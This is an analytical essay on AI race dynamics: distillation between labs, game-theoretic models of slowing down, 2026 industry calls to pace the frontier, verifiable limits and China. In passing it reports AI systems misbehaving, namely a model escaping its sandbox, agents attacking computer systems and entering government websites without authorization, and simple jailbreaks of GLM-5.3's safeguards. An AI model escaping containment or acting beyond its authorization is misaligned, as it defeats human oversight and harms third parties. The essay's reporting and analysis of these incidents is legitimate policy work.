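Other developers can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Just knowing that something can be done helps rivals, because it tells them the effort is worth making. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a similar cycle, in which a leader jumps ahead, then its rivals work out how it did so and close in. On its scale, Meta's Llama-2 scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

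A developer copying the leaders still has to find out which details matter and then start a new training run, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently have to do most of the research themselves despite what they learn from the leaders.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.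 A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the answer to a single expensive query.

The amount of computing power that distillation saves is uncertain. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be greater for one narrow skill, and they shrink when the student model is very small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with nearly the same number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent.

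In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and alleges that they took billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

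People disagree less about whether distillation happens than about how much it has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch's guess is consistent with both views. A fourfold saving is two doublings of computing power and a tenfold gap is a little over three, so distillation could close more than half of the gap and still leave much of it to other advances. But the guess rests on a few scattered examples, and the official has a reason to blame copying rather than the failure of American limits on chip exports.

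Distillation is the best evidence that a leading developer speeds up its rivals. A developer that sells access to a new model is also selling training data, whether it wants to or not. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which was only 95 days behind the frontier when it came out. If this is right, Anthropic's work helped speed up a rival, contrary to premise 2.

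Kimi K3 might not have been much worse without Anthropic, because Moonshot could have relied more heavily on OpenAI's and Google's models, which the agencies also list among its sources. Through distillation, the leaders as a group help the followers advance, but the effect of any one leader may be small, as it was for each of the three companies that would have reached superintelligence in 2030.

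Leaders can also benefit from their followers' work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Epoch AI likewise notes that rich labs can copy poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their weights. So when a leader speeds up its followers, their progress may in turn speed up the leader somewhat.

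### When a leader holds a model back

A good way to test whether a leading developer speeds up its rivals would be to stop them from benefiting from its work and see whether they slow down. Anthropic did something a little like this in the spring of 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, but gave access only to trusted defenders. This made it hard for rivals to train on the model's answers.

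*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later a rival's model, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, had similar abilities and could also build complete attacks. So Z.ai apparently did not need Mythos Preview's answers. But Anthropic had already made public that such a model was possible, and the security agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. The episode suggests that a leader can't stop a rival for long by withholding one model, but we can't infer from it how fast Z.ai would have moved if no American company had built such a model.

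Holding the model back did help, because defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. In the toy model, such work is part of s because it lowers the risk from whatever rivals build next.

### Safety spreads less easily than speed

The toy model's example sets s to one point, meaning that the developer's work makes rivals slightly safer. There are signs of this among the largest American companies. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Critics consider all of these policies too weak, and Anthropic has since dropped a central promise from its own, but the idea clearly spread.

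It has spread much less to the developers of open-weight models. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their finding is consistent with SaferAI's result for the earlier model.

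A rival has a strong commercial reason to copy a training method that makes its model more capable, and a weaker one to copy refusals that annoy its customers. Once a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. So s may be above zero for OpenAI and Google and close to zero for the rivals who worry safety researchers most. This is a problem for the defense, which relies on rivals being less careful.

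Some safety work also makes AI more useful, so it counts as both a benefit and a harm in estimates of a developer's impact. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main example. Researchers who cared about alignment published it in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn erratic language models into products that people wanted to use. Every major developer has copied it, and it has probably made their models safer and more profitable.

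### Did safety-minded researchers speed up AI?

Dario Amodei was one of the inventors of that method. Before he co-founded Anthropic, he helped lead the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Amodei wanted to try human feedback on a language model strong enough to hold a real conversation about values, which meant building a bigger one. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Hao writes that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once for GPT-3, though some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

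Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but not to release the model immediately. The company could then use its lead to make the model safe before less careful rivals caught up. His team also expected somebody else to scale up language models soon if OpenAI did not, which was an early form of the defense.

A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 argued that the team's expectation was wrong, and used Hao's reporting to show how slowly others moved. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT's success alarmed them. Meta's researchers asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. Chinese companies treated large language models as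 one project among many. DeepMind did put more resources into them because of GPT-3. Hao concludes that nobody in Silicon Valley other than OpenAI's backers put huge sums into scaling before ChatGPT.

The critic also traces some of the money to the team's work. Microsoft was considering investing $1 billion in OpenAI, and Bill Gates was the last important doubter. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Gates an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through. OpenAI spent most of the investment on Microsoft's computers, where it trained GPT-3. The team then published its methods and its findings on how performance improves with size, so that competitors could see what to do. The critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and gives Amodei's circle much of the responsibility.

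Google and Meta had the money and knowledge to race but were slow to react, which is good evidence that premise 1 was false in 2020. The length of the acceleration is much less certain. Google and Meta changed course because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after Amodei's group had left. If the group had never scaled up GPT-2, others at OpenAI might have done it later, since Ilya Sutskever was also keen to test what larger models could do. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the estimate of "a few years" will remain a guess.

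The best reply to the critic accepts that the group sped things up but denies that this did much harm. Chips keep getting cheaper, so if companies had ignored language models until, say, 2026, unused computing power would have accumulated, which researchers call a hardware overhang. The first company to take the models seriously could then have jumped from small models to enormous ones within months, leaving almost no time to study the systems in between. Paul Christiano, another inventor of learning from human feedback and a former OpenAI researcher, thinks in hindsight that reducing the overhang was a real benefit. He guesses that it mattered more than all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

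In the toy model, this reply amounts to claiming that each early month of acceleration added little risk. Suppose that Amodei's team brought superintelligence forward by 36 months and otherwise had the same effects as in the original example. If each month adds half a point of risk, the acceleration adds 18 points, far more than the 3.25 points that the team's other effects remove. At a tenth of that rate, it adds 1.8 points, and the work reduces risk overall. The break-even rate is about 0.09 points a month. Amodei's own view that the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach much about alignment supports a low figure. So does the possibility that a breakthrough three years early brings superintelligence forward by much less than three years, because chips and power plants become the next bottleneck.

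The critic answers that racing also increases the supply of chips. When OpenAI and its rivals bought more chips, Nvidia made more, and Sam Altman sought investment from the United Arab Emirates to build new chip factories. Companies that try to use up an overhang may therefore create the next one. Governments also need time to write laws and negotiate agreements, and they could have used the lost years to start, even before there were good models to study.

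Anthropic has probably affected the race less than its founders' earlier work did. A pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023 described plans to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the time. Anthropic was the first to offer a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, and later the first to release one that could operate a computer's browser. But ChatGPT had come out before any of this, and Google, Meta and the Chinese companies were already spending heavily. Defenders of Anthropic say the fair comparison is with a world led by OpenAI, not one in which nobody builds frontier AI. That seems right for 2023 but would have been much less clear in 2019, and the work of Anthropic's future founders was part of what changed in between.

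## Whether the race is a coordination problem

Any estimate of what one developer adds to the race has to assume how its rivals will behave. Premise 1 of the defense is that rivals will race whatever anyone does. Many people inside the AI companies disagree and describe the race as a coordination problem, in which everyone would prefer a joint outcome that nobody will bring about alone. If they are right, companies race partly because they can't count on each other to slow down, and an agreement or a law could change what the companies do.

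### Three kinds of race

Game theorists give each player a number, called a payoff, for each outcome. A higher payoff means the player prefers that outcome, all things considered, so a developer's payoffs can reflect its fear of a catastrophe as well as its profits. In the tables below, one developer and one rival each choose to slow down or race. The developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second. The numbers are only illustrations.

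The best-known structure is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather slow together than race together. But each does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and end up with 2. Trust can't solve this, because a developer certain that its rival would slow would still race. A penalty can make slowing the better choice. If a law took 3 points from every racer, racing would be worth 2 against a rival that slowed and −1 against one that raced, less than the 4 and 0 from slowing.

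An assurance game differs in a single number. Racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner would still have to live with a superintelligence that it didn't know how to control:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each company wants to slow down if it is sure the other will, and to race if it is sure the other will race. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

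In the last structure, the rival is a committed racer, a developer that would go on at full speed even if all the others slowed down:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 3 |

The developer has the same payoffs as in the assurance game, but the rival gains by racing whatever the developer does. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also races when nothing binds it, yet it would sign an enforceable agreement to slow, because it prefers a joint slowdown (4) to a general race (2). This rival would refuse, because it prefers a general race (3) to a joint slowdown (1). If the developer slowed alone, the rival's payoff would rise from 3 to 5. Since the rival will race either way, the developer can only choose between slowing alone (0) and racing (2).

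In all three tables, slowing alone is the developer's worst outcome, which isn't obviously right. In the toy model of counterfactual impact, taking part sometimes raised the overall risk. A developer whose participation would raise the risk might prefer slowing alone to joining a general race, and should then slow even if its rival is committed to racing.

### How sure a developer has to be

Even in the assurance game, the most hopeful of the three, a developer does better by slowing only if its rival is likely enough to slow too. Let p be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing yields 4 if the rival slows and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 4p. Racing yields 3 if the rival slows and 2 if it races, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is greater than 2/3. At 60 percent, slowing is worth 2.4 and racing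 2.6, so a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown and thinks its rival will probably slow may still decide to race.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are five, and any one of them can spoil a slowdown by racing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five slow is p⁵, where p is each rival's chance of slowing. That has to exceed 2/3, so p must be above about 92 percent. If p is 80 percent, all five slow only about a third of the time.

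The result is very different if the rivals' decisions depend on the same event. Suppose a law requiring all five to slow has an 80 percent chance of passing, and all five would obey it. The chance that all five slow is then 80 percent, which is above the threshold. A law can therefore help in an assurance game without imposing large penalties, because it gives everyone the same reason to expect the others to slow. An accident could do the same if it alarmed every company at once.

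The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In general, slowing is best when p exceeds

(R − S) / [(R − S) + (A − T)]

where A is the payoff if all slow, R if all race, S for slowing alone and T for racing alone. If a developer becomes more afraid of a general race, so that R falls from 2 to 1, the threshold drops from 67 to 50 percent. If racing alone looks more tempting and T rises to 3.5, the threshold goes up to 80 percent. And if slowing alone costs almost nothing, with S at 1.9, a 10 percent chance that the rival slows is enough. That could well describe a pause of two weeks, though hardly one of two years.

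### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky argued in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the coordination view is wrong. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he said he is not a neutral party.

Karnofsky argues that littering is wrong because the world would be better if everyone who thinks as the litterer does behaved differently. Racing to build AI would be wrong for the same reason if AI companies all wished they could slow down and raced only to beat each other. But he thinks too many developers have no such wish. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. He suspects that some people would happily accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world along with a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business ever. He compares a safety-minded company to someone surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, who would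 not be betraying a partner in a prisoner's dilemma by trying to kill the tigers before they attack.

Karnofsky expected such developers to be thrilled if Anthropic, a careful rival, quit, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring people who want to work at the frontier. Wiblin asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI might at least feel less pressure to hurry. Karnofsky replied that AI progress would slow down, but mostly because fewer people would be working on capabilities.

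He then imagined a far larger withdrawal, in which everyone in the world who considers AI extremely dangerous and wants it to go much slower stays away from AI companies. He expected even this to slow AI only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but he thought such a withdrawal would do harm on balance.

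One reply is that a developer should choose as if it were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Some philosophers defend this idea, known as non-causal decision theory, for cases in which people's choices are strongly correlated but don't cause one another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the rival makes the same choice as the developer with probability q. Slowing is then worth 4q and racing is worth 2q + 5(1 − q), so slowing is better if q exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. Karnofsky answered that his decision to leave the race has little or no correlation with anyone else's. If he is right, asking "what if everyone like me did this?" would mislead him, because the developers that matter are not like him.

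Karnofsky's argument counts against one developer slowing down alone or a like-minded minority leaving the race, but not against regulation. He told Wiblin that the only way to be really safe is to get out of the race and have everyone follow the same rules. A country can impose such rules on its own developers without a committed racer's consent. His case for staying in the race also depends on how many developers are committed racers, and in 2026 most leading developers said publicly that they were not.

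### What the developers said in 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control, and wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

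Some signatories added comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that a slower pace would provide badly needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is almost a definition of a coordination problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. An assurance game requires common knowledge because a company that wants to slow down also has to know that its rivals want to, and that they know the same about it.

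The list of signatories casts some doubt on Karnofsky's claim that AI would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries withdrew. By July 2026 that group seemed to include the research leaders of several of the biggest developers, who would be hard to replace. But the signatories asked for the option to slow down without promising to use it, and none of them offered to quit.

Pachocki went further in his September 6 essay *An Alien Mind*, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in a piece also called *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold off on further scaling unilaterally where necessary, but that it can't solve the problem alone and needs international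 coordination to enforce safety standards. OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He divided his proposals by how many parties each needs. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, companies in democracies would limit the pace of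 AI together, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the responses came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct. Musk's answer is the most surprising, because in 2025 he probably seemed committed to racing. He had signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but he founded xAI the same year and stayed out of later industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

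These choices were clearly linked, but by ordinary influence rather than the kind of link non-causal decision theory requires. Amodei published an essay, and his rivals read it and answered. So far this influence has affected only what people say, but it's a better reason to act than a hidden correlation would be, because a developer can see whether it works.

Altman told Fortune that he expected the leading companies to work out a plan together (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He had also told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other labs, but that it was unclear whether they would all agree. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, the companies still had only proposals. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they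 would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that this is a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

### Promises and actions

Endorsing a slowdown requires very little of a company, and may even benefit one that has no intention of slowing. In the assurance game, a developer that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise to slow and hope the rival believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that incentive is stronger because the corresponding payoffs are 5 and 2. A sincere company and an insincere one might therefore have posted the same reply to Amodei, so a rival learns little from reading it.

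The companies also had other reasons to speak up. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. This test is unfair to a company in an assurance game, which may sincerely want everyone to slow down but keep racing until it is confident that the others will. Still, slowing down would be stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than posting a message.

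OpenAI has already slowed its own work over safety concerns. In August it paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training again in September after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A few days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in finishing its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

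In another unilateral step, Anthropic delayed its next main training run. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish every act of restraint.

None of this stopped the releases. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) points out that Altman raised the idea of a joint pause during a series of rapid launches, including GPT-6 Astra. Less than eight weeks after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a chart of its models in Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) already included GPT-6.2 Astra and another internal model.

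The same data show how fast OpenAI was moving. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, before it learns to follow instructions. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki published the figures for 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 on, which is seven times faster. The acceleration began months before Amodei's essay, and companies plan large training runs well in advance, so these figures don't show whether the calls for a slowdown had any effect. But they do make six weeks look like a small concession. At the new rate, OpenAI's models improve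 by this measure almost as much in six weeks as they used to in ten months.

### Limits that rivals can check

A promise is more credible if rivals can check whether the company keeps it. Pachocki suggested perplexity as a common measure. Developers would agree on a level and commit not to train a model beyond it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a definite milestone. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for doing this despite the real disadvantage to itself. That disadvantage makes the disclosure more informative than an endorsement on social media.

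Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) is eager to collaborate on shared measures but doubts that this one would make a good limit by itself. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which is perplexity on another scale, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A company could therefore respect the limit and keep racing by spending more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the time to invent better training methods.

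Developers could also cheat outright. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could pass the test. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other proposals, and could form part of a larger agreement.

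A limit can work even if the check on it misses some cheats. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its rival will slow down. A rival that slows always passes the check, and a rival that races passes with probability x. If the rival passes, the developer should put the chance that it has slowed at 1/(1 + x). This exceeds the 2/3 that the assurance game requires as long as x is below one half, so the check only has to catch more than half of racers. With five independent rivals, the developer must be about 92 percent sure of each, so the check has to catch roughly 92 percent of racers.

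This is the main reason Amodei wants evaluators inside each company, where they could see how it trains its models, not just the figures it publishes. Altman has promised to admit them too, though OpenAI's pilot program looks more restrictive.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because competitors that agree to produce less can violate it. Amodei believes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both are right, because a company can pause its own training without permission but may need permission to sign a pact with its rivals that makes everyone pause.

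### China

An agreement among American companies leaves out Chinese developers, who are usually assumed to be the ones committed to racing. Some Chinese commentators do argue against slowing down. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", 2026) is a reply to Pachocki that first appeared on a WeChat account. It argues that a chaser who slows down will never catch up, and that international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards would write the leaders' present advantage into law. It recommends that China keep its own pace and treat alignment as a skill to master instead of a brake.

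The author also finds a contradiction in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's dangerous AI, but he also wants everyone to slow down. The author writes that if a company argues that it must be the fastest and that everyone should be slower, only the first will ever happen. Pachocki added that the need for defense must not become an excuse for recklessness, which the author considers a patch. The criticism is fair against a company that never slows, but weaker against OpenAI, which paused training once before the essay appeared and again two weeks after.

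The objection that developers who are behind would never catch up applies only to some designs. If every developer halves its speed, those behind stay behind. But under a shared ceiling, a company below it can keep going while the leaders wait. Under a limit like Pachocki's, Chinese developers could catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which should make a ceiling more attractive to China and less attractive to Washington. Amodei has promised that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, which fits a cut in speed better than a ceiling.

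He also admits that if democracies slow on their own by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but America's lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three to six months. American companies could gain something by slowing together, particularly since their rivals learn from their models and might slow too. Tighter controls on chip exports, which Amodei supports, could lengthen the lead. But to get the year or two he wants, American companies would probably need China to slow as well.

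The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. During a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded both steps. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It reports the Chinese account as being that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither statement mentions the pace of development.

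Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A hotline would be easier than anything on his list, so the talks are a long way from a coordinated slowdown. They are weak evidence against the idea that China will race whatever anyone does, but they don't yet show that it will slow down.

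Checking compliance would also be harder than counting missiles. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) explains that governments can monitor computing power fairly well, because advanced chips come from a small, specialized supply chain. But they can't easily monitor the invention of better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips a country has hidden become more dangerous, so an agreement may become less stable over time.

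Carlsmith adds that stopping is simpler than deciding when to start again. If countries want to use the pause for alignment research and then approve the next step together, they need a shared way to judge whether a new system is safe. That might force them to show each other algorithms they would rather keep secret. He also worries that international control could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. He still thinks humanity should build the ability to slow or stop AI development. He points out that even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment research, the time they have for it matters. Supporters of automated alignment therefore have as much reason to want a slowdown as critics do.

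### Which structure fits

The events of 2026 don't fit any one table, partly because the structure changes with the size of the slowdown. Companies have taken small steps alone and proposed large ones for everybody:

| Company | What it has done alone | What it proposes for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next; a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; limits on the pace of the frontier |
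| OpenAI | Two pauses in frontier training; a delayed release; publication of its perplexity figures | Shared limits that no lab crosses without adequate safeguards |

Short delays seem worthwhile whatever rivals do. An unreleased model that attacks other people's computers is dangerous and embarrassing to its own developer, and fixing it shortens the developer's lead by only a few weeks. A company can't use premise 1 to excuse skipping such delays, because they are in its own interest.

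Anthropic thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days, rather than 14, is right for the industry, but it does not impose the longer wait on itself alone. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a similar point. It gives figures on how Anthropic uses AI and computing power internally, which Anthropic expects to change if companies coordinate on pacing. Unlike a committed racer, a company in a coordination problem has reason to behave this way. The gap between the two waits suggests that such a company might slow down much further if its rivals were bound to do the same.

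This is a point against Karnofsky. At least two of the leading developers act as if they would prefer a joint slowdown, and Musk and Hassabis have said they would too, although their companies have not yet made a comparable pause. Karnofsky may still be right about a unilateral exit. None of these companies announced a slowdown in response to OpenAI's August pause, and nobody knows how they would respond to a year-long one. He may also be right about China, or about a developer that is too small to matter now but would grow if the leaders stopped.

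Premise 1 therefore looks too strong for the leading American companies. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that they will keep racing unless a rule binds their rivals as well. A company that relies on this claim has to want such a rule and work for it, since the rule would remove its excuse for racing.

It is harder to tell whether these companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The two differ only in what a company would do if it were confident that all its rivals had slowed, and no company has yet been in that position. Good evaluators and published figures might be enough to start a slowdown in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company would speed up once it learned that its rivals had slowed. Since nobody can rule out a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties as well as evaluators.

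## The charge that the defense is self-fulfilling

If leading developers would slow down once they expected their rivals to, then a company that keeps announcing that nobody can stop the race may help to make this true, because its rivals will be less likely to expect a slowdown.

A belief is self-fulfilling if acting on it or announcing it raises the chance that it comes true. The usual example is a bank run, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and cause it to fail. A merely convenient belief benefits whoever holds it but doesn't affect the facts, such as a smoker's belief that doctors exaggerate the dangers of smoking. Other beliefs, such as a forecast of an eclipse, are true whatever anyone thinks.

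A belief can be both convenient and self-fulfilling, and it can be only partly self-fulfilling. Suppose the chance of a race to superintelligence is 70 percent if nobody calls it inevitable and 90 percent if everybody does. Then calling it inevitable adds 20 percentage points, but most of the danger was already there. Defenders can't answer the charge by pointing out that the race they predicted has happened, because self-fulfilling predictions also come true. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, can cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

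The best example in AI is a forecast that came true partly because the team that made it acted on it. Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI scaled up language models partly because it expected somebody else to do so soon. Google and Meta were in no hurry until that work led to ChatGPT, which gave them a reason to race.

### Michael Dickens's argument

The blogger Michael Dickens thinks automated alignment is a bad plan because nobody knows how hard alignment is, nobody has ever used this method, and failure would be catastrophic. He imagines NASA trying to reach the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. It builds rockets out of wood and reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak.

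Dickens nevertheless grants that the defense has a respectable form. A company could admit that its plan may well kill everyone, and argue that some other company would otherwise build superintelligence with even worse methods. He thinks this is mistaken but understandable. His complaint is that companies don't say it, and he argues that their silence helps to create the situation that the defense describes:

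1. Companies publish alignment roadmaps without calling the plan a dangerous last resort.
2. This hides how hard the problem is.
3. The public and governments therefore take the risk less seriously than they otherwise would.
4. Weak public concern makes it harder to coordinate a slowdown.
5. Without a slowdown, safety-minded developers feel forced to follow the dangerous plan as their least bad option.

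He wants AI companies to begin every major safety proposal with a warning that the plan is frighteningly risky and that they are following it only because too few people agree about the danger.

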